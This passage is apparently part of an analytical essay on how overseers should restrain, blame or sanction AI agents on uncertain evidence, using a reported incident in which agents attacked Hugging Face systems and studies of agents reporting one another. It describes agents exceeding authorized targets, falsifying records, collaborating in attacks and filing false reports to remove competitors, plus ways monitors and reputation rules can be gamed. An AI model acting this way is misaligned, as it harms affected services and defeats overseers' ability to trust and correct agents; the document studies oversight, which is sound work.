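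The two rules disagree about an agent known to have been on the board at the peak. Its probability of guilt is over 90 percent, and the threshold rule recommends removal above 85.3 percent. But this overseer, unlike the jury in Prisoners, can read the transcript to see what the agent did. At 90 percent, removal has an expected loss of 6, so a reading that settled whether the agent was guilty would be worth up to 6. METR spent about $400,000 on AI use to investigate some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, and part of that paid for answering other questions. If reading the transcript costs less than the expected loss from removal, the threshold rule also favours reading first.

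Reading the transcripts leaves some doubt. In about 7 percent of them, agents had falsified part of the record. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Other copies of Sol had joined the attack, so some of the agents under review had the same weights as their reviewers.

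A classifier searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct. It flagged ten, but METR judged that only three to six of the flags were correct. It would have been hasty to praise all ten agents for their scruples, and it would be just as hasty to blame agents based on flags of the same quality.

An agent's reasoning can help show whether it knew it was breaking a rule, which a log of commands may leave unclear. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which suggests it knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Other evidence suggests that some agents may have had an excuse. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the AI analysts classified 25 as acting partly on an assignment from another agent, though nobody checked these labels closely. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate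 in certain cases. An overseer could therefore know that an agent took part without knowing how much blame it deserved.

### Is the accused the instance or the model?

Most of the agents on the board were copies of a single model. When agents share weights, what one copy does is evidence about a disposition that every copy has. This differs from Prisoners, where how twenty-four men behave is no evidence of the twenty-fifth man's character.

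The same figure can therefore be merely statistical evidence against one copy of a model and direct evidence against the model itself. The 62 percent is like the bus company's market share when an overseer uses it to blame a single copy of the internal model. As evidence against the model, it passes the causal and sensitivity tests, because the model's tendency to join such an attack helped to produce the figure, which would have been much lower without that tendency.

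The figure doesn't establish a general tendency to attack. The agents influenced one another, so 700 participants provide far fewer than 700 independent observations. ExploitGym's designers also estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the way the task demands, and METR thinks this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The figure describes what the model does when many of its copies have impossible tasks and can see others cheating. A figure from an older model in the same family would be even weaker evidence, because that model has different weights.

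Correcting a disposition is different from blaming an act. A developer retrains a model to change what its copies will do in future. To decide whether to retrain, the developer needs to know how probable the unwanted behaviour is, how harmful it would be and what the retraining would cost. The behaviour need not have happened outside a test. Statistical evidence can justify retraining, as it justifies the doctor's choice of drug in Buchak's example. A mistaken flag in the training data is still a problem, but mainly because it teaches the model the wrong lesson, not because an innocent instance is blamed.

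The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. Answering these two questions doesn't require deciding which instances were guilty.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated a model, encrypted it and withdrew researchers' access. Judging by METR's note, this was apparently the internal model. If the agent that stood aside was a copy of that model, OpenAI locked away its weights along with the attackers'. That would be unjust as a verdict on that agent, but a precaution against the model's disposition implies no verdict on any copy.

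A sanction against an instance also has to attach to something that outlasts the instance. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, and a finished run can't lose standing. In Johnson's rules for shared knowledge bases, the mark attaches to an API key, the credential an agent uses to connect, so it may affect whatever the key's owner runs next. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and get new credentials. *How to Count AIs* proposes penalizing whatever unit has stable and coherent goals, which might be a whole group of copies. Overseers often can't tell which instance acted. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that identifiers for single instances and auditable logs of agents' actions were still at an early stage.

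### Can an AI agent be blamed at all?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding other people. From the participant stance, one resents them or feels grateful to them, and expects them to answer for what they do. From the objective stance, one sees them as something to manage, treat or train. Williams (2023) applies this contrast to machines in *Rage Against the Machine*. Williams doubts that anger at a machine is always irrational, but argues that such anger doesn't make the machine responsible unless it can reason with people and help shape their moral norms.

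Williams was writing about ChatGPT in early 2023. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent that wanted to email the owner of a dataset first asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first agent complied. This looks a little like reasoning about norms, although both agents were using a system they had no permission to access. Williams could reply that the agents were play-acting.

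In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and answer for them, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because its reading has meaning only for people. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. In his view, the element of chance makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make it the model's choice.

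If Keshet is right, it would be odd to condemn one copy of an agent and praise another. Two copies with the same weights and prompt can act differently because of a random draw, and neither is responsible for that difference.

Keshet's argument assumes that this mechanism leaves no room for acting on reasons. But he allows that thoughts with meaning of their own may have a physical basis, so describing the mechanism isn't enough to show that a model lacks them. He also writes that training doesn't use sampling. That is true when a model learns to predict text, but developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own actions and rewards the successful ones. This weakens the case that agents only reproduce patterns in human writing, though it doesn't prove that they act for reasons.

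*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a rival camp that thinks a complex enough system could have the capacities for moral agency. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can be morally responsible in an important everyday sense. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. He proposes testing for such commitments empirically, roughly by checking whether the system can keep pursuing a goal efficiently by making suitable changes to itself.

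List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, also looks to behaviour. He asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that makes choices, and he doesn't require its algorithm to be random or unpredictable. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that this mistakes functional autonomy for free will. It cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. That research shows what people think free will requires, and they could be wrong.

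An overseer could in principle test an agent against Fleig-Goldstein's condition or List's. It is hard to see what test would satisfy Keshet, since he counts even fluent moral reasoning as imitation. The dispute is unlikely to end soon, so an overseer needs a rule that works whoever is right.

### Blaming the people behind the agent

If AI agents can't be blamed, the knowledge requirement doesn't protect them, because it limits only blame and managing an agent isn't blaming it. An overseer could then weigh probabilities and downsides to decide even whether to remove an agent permanently, much as someone does when scrapping a car that is probably unsafe.

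People or organisations other than the agent may still be to blame. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to escape responsibility. The knowledge requirement applies to these people and organisations as it does to anyone else accused.

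An accuser needs to know more than that OpenAI's agents took part in the attack to blame OpenAI for it, for instance. According to METR, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and made repairs, then approved a restart on 7 July. Whether the restart was careless depends on what the staff knew by then and what they could have done. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so its report can't settle this. The 58 percent figure can't settle it either, and neither can a statistic about how often AI companies are careless.

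The person closest to a machine when it fails isn't always the right one to accuse. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, builds on the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which that person takes too much of the blame. The study also separates moral blame from financial responsibility. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) points to vicarious liability, under which a supervisor can be held responsible for a subordinate's misconduct. A company might therefore have to pay for harm even if it wasn't known to be at fault, though the claimant would still need to prove that the company's agent caused the harm.

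### Where the two rules disagree

The next table supposes that agents can be blamed and uses the same losses as before.

| Case | Threshold rule | Knowledge requirement | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged run, 48 percent | Pause | Pause, but don't blame | Yes |
| Random agent from the board, 58 percent | Pause | Pause, but don't blame | Yes |
| Agent on the board at the peak, over 90 percent, log unread | Remove as guilty | Pause, but don't blame | No |
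| Bare classifier score, 98 percent | Remove as guilty | Pause, and probably don't blame | Probably not |
| Intact log of the act, 99 percent | Remove as guilty | Blame for the act | Yes |
| Model whose copies often misbehave | Retrain if worth the cost | No objection to retraining | Yes |
| Developer accused only because most such developers are careless, 90 percent | Penalise, if the threshold is below 90 percent | Don't blame | No |

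The rules give different verdicts when guilt is very probable but nobody has looked at what the accused did. An overseer can usually resolve the conflict by reading the log, unless the log is missing. Even METR estimated that its transcripts covered only a bit over 90 percent of what the agents did on the board.

### Combining the rules

An overseer can restrain an agent when the probability that it misbehaved is high enough, given the harm that could come from wrongly restraining it or from failing to restrain it. It can reserve blame, or a lasting mark on the agent's record, for cases where it also has good evidence of what that particular agent did. In the Hugging Face case, an overseer following this approach would pause every agent on the board, read the transcripts, mark the records of the agents whose transcripts show them attacking, and deal with the model's disposition separately.

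The restriction on lasting marks makes sense even if agents can't be blamed. A mark on an account can harm its human owner, and the mark tends to remain after the evidence for it is forgotten. If an overseer is 58 percent sure about an agent and records that it "attacked Hugging Face", the next overseer may take this as fact. Recording that the agent "used the board, transcript unread" is accurate and preserves the doubt.

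The combined rule can lead to a higher expected loss. Suppose 100 agents are each 90 percent likely to be guilty and their logs are lost. On the table's figures, the expected loss is 600 if the overseer removes them all and 920 if it pauses them all. A defender of the rule has to accept the extra 320 or argue that the figures understate how bad it is to condemn about ten innocent agents. The overseer could avoid some of the loss by removing all 100 as a precaution, keeping their weights and memory and recording no finding of guilt.

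### When does a pause become a punishment?

One objection to this approach is that an overseer who isn't allowed to punish an agent could exclude it indefinitely and call this protection. The agent's user would then lose as much as under a ban, even though the evidence was too weak to justify one.

Part of the answer is that the cost of a pause grows with time. Suppose that pausing an innocent agent costs 2 units a day and the other losses stay the same. A pause of *t* days is then better than doing nothing only if

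$$p > \frac{2t}{90+2t}$$

Pausing an agent for one day is justified if it is at least 2.2 percent likely to be guilty, but a thirty-day pause requires a probability of at least 40 percent. An agent that is 48 percent likely to be guilty can be paused for about 41 days. An overseer who counts the losses from the pause has to find better evidence by then or let the agent resume work.

Even a short pause can be a punishment if the overseer intends it as one, so what would end the pause is a better guide than how much it burdens the agent. The pause is a restraint if the overseer is still looking for evidence and would release the agent on finding it innocent. An overseer that has stopped looking, or would keep the agent out as an example to others, is punishing it and needs enough evidence to justify punishment.

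Sometimes the transcript is lost and the overseer can't gather more evidence. The overseer can then return the agent to work with narrower permissions, which limits the possible harm without concluding that it misbehaved. A restriction on a whole model can reasonably last longer, because the evidence for it concerns the weights themselves. The developer can lift that restriction once retraining and new tests show that the disposition to misbehave is gone.

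## Can several weak accusations add up to a sanction?

While an agent is paused because of one uncertain alarm, the overseer may have another monitor check the same act, or find that the agent has done other suspicious things. More evidence about the same act makes that act more or less probable, but evidence about several acts can make it nearly certain that the agent did something wrong even when each act remains in doubt.

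### Two alarms about one act

In the running example, one flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 puts the odds of guilt at 10:11, or 48 percent. If an equally good monitor with independent errors also flags the run, the odds rise to 900:11, or about 98.8 percent. If the second monitor doesn't flag it, the probability falls to about 8 percent, because a guilty run is about a tenth as likely as an innocent one to go unflagged.

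Independence here means that, among innocent runs, a false alarm from one monitor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and that the same holds for misses among guilty runs. Monitors can easily fail this condition, for instance if both mistake authorised security tests for attacks. The table assumes that the second monitor flags 90 percent of the guilty runs the first one flagged, and varies how often it repeats the first one's false alarms.

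| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Probability of guilt after both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 9 | 89% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 62% |
| 90% | 1 | 48% |

The second monitor's overall false alarm rate could be 1 percent in every row, so the overseer can't use that rate to work out how much evidence a second flag adds. The overseer can find out by running the second monitor on runs that the first monitor flagged and a careful investigation cleared.

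Reviewers built on the same language model are especially likely to share errors. Johnson describes their judgements as correlated draws from one distribution and notes that no voting procedure can remove a blind spot they all share. Reviewers can also lose their independence by copying one another. In Johnson's simulation of a shared knowledge base, hiding votes until everyone had voted raised the share of accepted entries that were good from 74.4 to 82.6 percent. Reputation and deliberation contributed less. The size of the gain from hiding votes depends on how Johnson programmed the simulated agents, a tenth of which followed the reviewer with the highest reputation.

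### When to stop checking

An overseer who can keep ordering checks needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The overseer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results as they arrive. It condemns the agent if the product rises to an upper limit *A*, clears it if the product falls to a lower limit *B*, and otherwise orders another check. If *α* is the share of innocent agents it is willing to condemn and *β* the share of guilty ones it is willing to clear, the limits are approximately

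$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations of the same kind, Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates as low.

An overseer that starts with a 48 percent probability of guilt gained nothing from one review by the reviewer who confirms 80 percent of true alarms and 20 percent of false ones, because it would pause the agent whatever the reviewer decided. A series of independent reviews of this accuracy can change the decision. Once confirmations outnumber dismissals by two, the probability of guilt is about 94 percent, above the 85.3 percent threshold for removal. Once dismissals outnumber confirmations by three, it is about 1.4 percent, low enough to release the agent. Stopping at these points corresponds to *A* = 16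 and *B* = 1/64. This rule takes 3.2 reviews on average if the agent is guilty and 4.5 if it is innocent, and it removes about 6 percent of innocent agents and releases about 1.5 percent of guilty ones. If reviews take very little time and effort, the overseer should set wider limits to make fewer mistakes.

The rule also guards against a common abuse, which is to count only the alarms. If an overseer ran a monitor with a 1 percent false alarm rate over 100 innocent runs, it would get at least one alarm 63 percent of the time. In Wald's test, checks that raise no alarm lower the product, so an innocent agent has at most a one-in-*A* chance of ever reaching the upper limit. This protection disappears if the checks are not independent. Two copies of one reviewer, for example, could raise the product to 16 even though they provide only one opinion.

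### Several acts, none of them proved

The economists Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, give the example of a defendant who faces two independent charges, each 80 percent probable. If the threshold is 90 percent, a court acquits him of both, although the probability that he committed at least one of the crimes is

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.96$$

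The same court may convict someone else of a single crime at 91 percent.

Harel and Porat, in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, argue that courts should sometimes convict a defendant who faces several charges even if none of them can be proved individually. In their example, a man is charged with a pickpocketing and an unrelated rape, each 90 percent probable, and conviction requires 95 percent. He is 99 percent likely to have committed at least one of them, so they would convict him of an unspecified offence and give him the punishment for the less serious one. They claim that aggregation would reduce mistaken verdicts, improve deterrence and make enforcement cheaper, but they would allow it only under strict conditions that stop prosecutors from abusing it.

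Aggregating probabilities across charges can also help the accused. Someone who faces ten independent charges, each 96 percent probable, would normally be convicted of all ten at a 95 percent threshold. But the probability that he committed all ten is only 66 percent, and the probability that he committed at least nine is 94 percent, so a court that aggregated would punish him for eight.

Employers already add up weak accusations when they dismiss someone after a string of unproved complaints. Pei and Strulovici quote Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who think the criminal law's reasons for refusing to add up weak charges often don't apply elsewhere.

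But the 96 percent figure holds only if the two charges are independent. If both rest on one witness who is either honest or lying about everything, then both are true or both are false, and the probability of at least one offence is still 80 percent. *On the Inadmissibility of the Aggregated Probabilities Principle* (2014) argues that treating such dependence correctly would make aggregation impractical. The difficulty is greater for AI agents, because one misreading by a monitor can produce the same false flag in hundreds of runs.

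Aggregation also makes the verdict depend on old cases. Futility Closet's *New Light* (2017) retells a puzzle about two men, Peter and Paul. Peter was acquitted of an earlier crime that he was 90 percent likely to have committed, and Paul served a sentence for one that he was 95 percent likely to have committed. Each now faces a new charge of which he is 90 percent likely to be guilty. Peter is 99 percent likely to be guilty of at least one crime and has never been punished, so a court that aggregates convicts him. Paul is only 85.5 percent likely to be guilty of both crimes and has already been punished for one, so the court acquits him, even though he has a criminal record and the evidence on the new charge is identical. A defender of aggregation could accept this because the court is now judging each man's whole history, but then Peter's earlier acquittal would give him very little protection.

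Another objection is that the verdict wouldn't specify what the agent did. *Should Criminals Be Convicted of Unspecific Offences?* (2015) defends acquitting a man who is suspected of either a murder or a rape, confesses to "a terrible crime" and then falls silent. It argues that jurors can't picture an unspecified offence in enough detail to be confident of it, and that the public can't tell what the court is condemning. An automated overseer doesn't need to picture the offence, but a record that an agent "did one of these two things" gives the developer little help in working out which act to correct and gives the agent's user nothing definite to contest.

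It is also unclear how much aggregation improves incentives. *Aggregation and Law*, a 2012 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, points out that parties to a contract could agree to have a court aggregate their claims but apparently don't. Suppose a seller faces two claims for 100 each, and the evidence is equally likely to put both at 40 percent probability or both at 60 percent. If the court judges the claims separately, the seller pays nothing at 40 percent and 200 at 60 percent, which averages 100. If the court aggregates them, the seller pays 100 for one breach in either case. Its expected payment is the same, so it has the same reason to keep its promises. Aggregation makes the verdicts more accurate, but the errors it removes would have averaged out anyway.

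Overseers of AI agents face a further problem because agents do so much work. In the running example, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that even an unflagged run involved misbehaviour. Over 3,000 such runs, if they are independent, the chance of at least one offence is about 95 percent. An overseer who aggregated over everything an agent had done would therefore find almost any agent guilty once it had worked for long enough, even if no monitor had ever flagged it.

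The overseer has to compare the number of flags with the number of runs, and judge how often the agent misbehaves rather than whether it ever has. In 3,000 runs, a perfectly behaved agent would collect about 30 false flags, and an agent that misbehaved at the average rate would collect about 57 flags. Thirty flags are therefore evidence that an agent is better than average. But if the overseer gives each flag the usual 48 percent chance of being correct and combines them, it will be practically certain that the agent is guilty.

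Aggregating accusations is much easier to defend when the aim is restraint. If an agent is 80 percent likely to have leaked one file and 80 percent likely to have leaked another, the overseer can withdraw its access to files without deciding which leak was real. *Aggregation and Law* describes a similar case in which radiation from a factory raises the number of cancers from 100 to 125 a year. No patient can show that the factory caused their illness, but a court that considered all the claims together could make the factory pay 20 percent of the total harm. Similarly, a developer could have to pay for the expected damage done by a thousand copies of its agent, without a finding against any particular copy.

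### When the accusers have motives

So far the accusations have been readings from a monitor, which gains nothing by raising an alarm. Witnesses may have reasons to lie or keep quiet, and so may agents that report one another. Pei and Strulovici show that combining such accusations can make them almost worthless as evidence.

In the model, a potential offender, such as a manager, has two opportunities to commit a crime, and a different witness observes each. Each witness wants a guilty manager punished, but may also have a grudge or loyalty unrelated to the crime. Accusing the manager exposes a witness to harm, such as retaliation, and the harm is greater if he isn't convicted. A judge convicts if the probability that the manager committed at least one crime passes a threshold. The punishment is much larger than his gain from the crime.

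The argument runs as follows:

1. A single accusation can't be enough to convict. If it were, two would convict for certain, and the manager would never risk a crime. But then the judge would have no reason to believe the accusations.
2. The judge therefore convicts only if both witnesses accuse, and even then not always. One accusation does the manager no harm, so he commits at most one crime.
3. A witness who has seen a crime can infer that the other witness saw nothing and will probably stay silent. Accusing alone means retaliation without a conviction, so this witness is less willing to speak.
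4. A witness who has seen nothing thinks it more likely that the other saw a crime. If this witness has a grudge, a false accusation now looks safer.
5. As the punishment grows relative to the gain from crime, these effects bring the likelihood ratio of an accusation close to 1.

If accusations carry almost no information, they barely change the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt, so the estimate can reach the threshold only if it was already close. The manager's probability of committing a crime therefore settles just below the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, he offends almost 10 percent of the time and 90 percent of the people convicted are innocent. With a threshold of 95 percent, few convictions are wrong, but he offends almost 95 percent of the time.

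Judging each charge separately prevents a second accusation from making the first charge more probable, so in equilibrium two accusations make conviction exactly twice as likely as one does. A witness no longer needs the other to accuse as well, and their accusations become informative again. The disadvantage is that the manager sometimes commits both crimes.

Which rule leads to fewer crimes depends mostly on how rare malicious accusers are. The model measures this with *R*, the likelihood ratio of an accusation under the separate rule. With a 90 percent threshold for each charge and *R* = 50, the model gives about 0.31 expected crimes out of a possible two under the separate rule, compared with about 0.92 under an aggregate rule that convicts the same share of innocent people. With *R* = 2, it gives 1.64 under the separate rule and 0.98 under the aggregate one. The case for judging charges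 separately is therefore strong only if most accusers are fairly truthful.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the model, considers other remedies. A milder punishment can make accusations credible again, because one report may then be enough to convict. Crime becomes less likely, though those who do offend tend to have more victims. Rewarding a witness who accuses alone would offset the retaliation, but it costs money and encourages collusion. The problem disappears when there is only one witness, and a harsher punishment then makes the report more informative and crime rarer.

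The model doesn't apply to a classifier that scores logs, since the risk of retaliation doesn't affect the classifier's scores. The model also assumes that everyone reasons correctly about everyone else, which language models may not do. It is most relevant to platforms that remove an agent once enough others have complained about it.

### Agents that report one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested such platforms with language models in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents compete for votes from simulated social media users. In the second, chatbots answer the same request and compete for users' preference. In the third, fishing companies share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they take too much. The agents receive written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and can report one another. An agent that the platform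 removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. They made others with prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit order to use the reporting system as a weapon. They used a larger language model to determine which agents had really broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and when it was wrong, it was usually too lenient.

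At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors. In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest, since an overfishing rival reduces everyone's catch while a deceptive advertiser is just another competitor. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports led the platform to remove every company from the lake within three rounds.

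Ye and Steinhardt then tried four better systems. The simplest has a very small language model check each report and removes the accused only if the checker is confident. This filters out many false reports, but a liar can try again in the next round without penalty. A harsher version, Backfire, removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. That deters liars, but it punishes a reporter as severely for an honest mistake or a checker's error as for a campaign of false accusations.

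The other two systems give each reporter a reputation *ρ*. If the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its reputation in the simpler version, RepVote, is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

A newcomer starts at 2/3, or 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the checker looks at the accused only when this score reaches 0.67. One report from a newcomer is enough. An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports, and keeps its standing for ever as long as fewer than a third are false. The other version, EscRepVote, therefore makes each false report more expensive than the last:

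$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

Ye and Steinhardt set *k* to 3. The table gives the reputation of an agent with no upheld reports, and the number of upheld reports it would need to get back to 0.67.

| False reports | RepVote | Needed to recover | EscRepVote | Needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

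An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote without losing its initial standing, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

These systems sensibly use weak accusations to decide whom to examine. Four reports from agents with a reputation of 0.17 add up to 0.67, which is enough for the platform to examine the accused. The platform can remove the accused only if the checker finds a violation in what it did. A false report never gets its author removed and only reduces the weight of that author's later reports.

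Ye and Steinhardt score each system by how well it removes bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. They tested the systems in three environments, each with four kinds of bad agent. The next table shows the results for the badly trained agents and for those explicitly told to abuse the reporting system.

| System | Marketing, trained | Marketing, told | Chatbot, trained | Chatbot, told | Fishing, trained | Fishing, told |
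|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first in five, all with agents prompted to abuse the system, because such agents file so many false reports that they remove themselves. But Backfire did worse than chance against the badly trained chatbots. An overseer that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect therefore has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

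The rankings are less certain than they look. Against the badly trained marketing agents, EscRepVote with *k* = 3 scored 2.76 in the main experiment but 3.40 in a separate test of different values of *k*. The only apparent difference is that the separate test used four random seeds instead of eight. Many of the gaps between systems are no larger than the gap between these two scores. The scoring also counts an agent as bad for a whole run if it broke any rule at any point, so a removal can count as correct even if the report behind it was false.

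Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a sophisticated attacker could target the checker directly. They tested no penalty milder than removal. Their mathematical analysis covers a single reporter with fixed habits, so it may not hold for a coordinated group or an agent that watches its own reputation and adapts.

EscRepVote has another weakness that would not show up in only 15 rounds. Its penalties never expire, so the reputation of any reporter with a constant error rate eventually falls towards zero, even if the reporter is honest. An honest agent that is wrong in 2 percent of its reports would fall below a newcomer's standing by about its 800th report. A platform could let old penalties expire, but that would also help a dishonest agent that is willing to wait.

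### Faults that should not count as offences

A long list of violations may also have a single, innocent cause. For example, a software bug might make an agent submit a hundred malformed entries. An overseer who treated each entry as a separate offence would be counting the same fault repeatedly.

Johnson's rules for shared knowledge bases deal with this by quarantining agents that appear to be broken. The system gives a quarantined agent's votes less weight and sends its contributions to a low-priority queue, but doesn't add its faults to the count that leads to suspension and bans. It treats random errors as a sign of malfunction, and errors that consistently favour bad entries over good ones as a sign of an adversary. The quarantine has a time limit, because an agent that stays broken would keep wasting reviewers' effort. After that, an unrepaired agent faces the ordinary sanctions, so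 it can be punished because its operator was slow to fix it.

Johnson claims that the probability of seriously sanctioning an honest or broken agent is bounded, but argues for this informally and doesn't derive a figure. The simulation can't provide one because it never triggered a sanction. Its results list false positive rates of 3.3 and 6.8 percent for sanctions, but these stay the same when sanctions are switched off, so they can't be the share of agents wrongly sanctioned.

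One step of the informal argument also seems backwards. Johnson relies on a wide window of 50 rounds to stop occasional errors from accumulating into a sanction. But if the system counts violations within the window, a wider window makes that more likely. Suppose three violations lead to suspension, and an honest agent has a 1 percent chance each round of being wrongly recorded as committing one. If the errors are independent, the probability of three or more is about 0.01 percent in a 10-round window and about 1.4 percent in a 50-round window. If a single bug causes false violations three rounds in a row, the agent is suspended with either window.

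## How does the rule change the agents' behaviour?

The thresholds derived earlier assume a fixed base rate, but one purpose of a sanction is to make misbehaviour rarer. If agents, or the people who deploy them, can foresee how the overseer will respond to a flag, the rule affects how many agents misbehave. That changes the probability that a flagged run involved misbehaviour.

### The deterrence condition

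Suppose that an agent gains *g* from misbehaving and loses *S* whenever the monitor flags it, because the overseer sanctions every flagged agent. As before, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. An agent that misbehaves can expect *g* − *dS*. One that behaves well can expect −*fS*, because the monitor sometimes flags it anyway. Behaving well is at least as good when

$$(d-f)\,S \ge g$$

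If *g* is 10 and the monitor is the one from the running example, with *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, the sanction must be at least 10/0.89, or about 11.2. Raising the false alarm rate to 45 percent would raise this minimum to about 22.2, and so would lowering the detection rate to 46 percent instead, because either change narrows the gap between the two rates to 0.45. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence as much as missed offences do, because an agent that may be sanctioned anyway gains less by behaving well.

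When the two rates are equal, no sanction deters anyone, however harsh. Merely statistical evidence has this defect, and Enoch, Spectre and Fisher base their argument from incentives on it.

Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, derives the same condition with one more factor, the share of acts that the enforcer examines. If the overseer monitors only one run in ten, the sanction has to be about 112 instead of 11.2. Blocking reduces the sanction needed. If the monitor can stop an act before it takes effect, a detected agent loses its gain and also suffers the sanction. The condition becomes (*d* − *f*)*S* ≥ (1 − *d*)*g*, and a sanction of about 1.1 is enough.

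If deterrence is all that matters, the condition also implies that the overseer should sanction on surprisingly weak evidence. Sanctioning on a new kind of evidence raises *d* by the probability that a guilty run produces it, and raises *f* by the probability that an innocent run does. The gap between *d* and *f* widens as long as the evidence is more probable from a guilty run than from an innocent one. Kaplow shows that the best rule is therefore to sanction on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1. The base rate doesn't matter, so the overseer should sanction a flagged agent whether the flag makes guilt 48 percent probable or only 1 percent.

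### The commitment problem

An overseer that cares about the case in front of it will find this rule hard to follow. Suppose the threat works and misbehaviour falls from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 runs, the monitor now flags 0.9 guilty runs on average and about 100 innocent ones, so the probability that a flagged run is guilty is about 0.9 percent. On the losses in the three-act table, even a pause isn't worthwhile when that probability is below 2.2 percent, so an overseer that acts on its credence will ignore the flag. Once agents can foresee this, the sanction no longer deters them, and misbehaviour rises until flags are worth acting on again.

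The level at which misbehaviour settles depends on the overseer's response. The overseer removes an agent only if the probability of guilt is above 85.3 percent, or odds of 5.8 to 1. A flag from the monitor multiplies the odds by 90, so the odds before the flag must be above 5.8/90, which corresponds to misbehaviour in about 6 percent of runs. If misbehaviour is rarer than that, the overseer removes nobody, and if it is more common, the overseer removes every agent the monitor flags. Misbehaviour therefore settles at around 6 percent if enough agents are tempted.

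A harsher sanction does not lower this floor. When agents misbehave in 6 percent of runs, the overseer is indifferent between removing a flagged agent and pausing it. If an agent loses nothing from a pause, the overseer only has to remove enough flagged agents to make misbehaving unprofitable. With *g* = 10, that means removing about 56 percent of them if an agent loses 20 from removal and 28 percent if it loses 40, but agents misbehave in 6 percent of runs in both cases. The floor would rise if the harsher sanction also made the overseer consider a wrongful removal worse.

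Better evidence lowers the floor. If a flag had a likelihood ratio of 207, the figure for both stages of Claude Code's monitor, the floor would be about 2.7 percent. Friedman and Wickelgren (2006) reach the same conclusion about trials in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*. If jurors reason correctly from imperfect evidence, some crime always remains, and harsher penalties can't reduce it below a certain rate, though better evidence can.

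The problem is much milder when a false alarm does little harm. The same calculation for a pause gives a floor of about 1 misbehaving run in 4,050. But this helps only if a pause is enough to deter agents or their operators.

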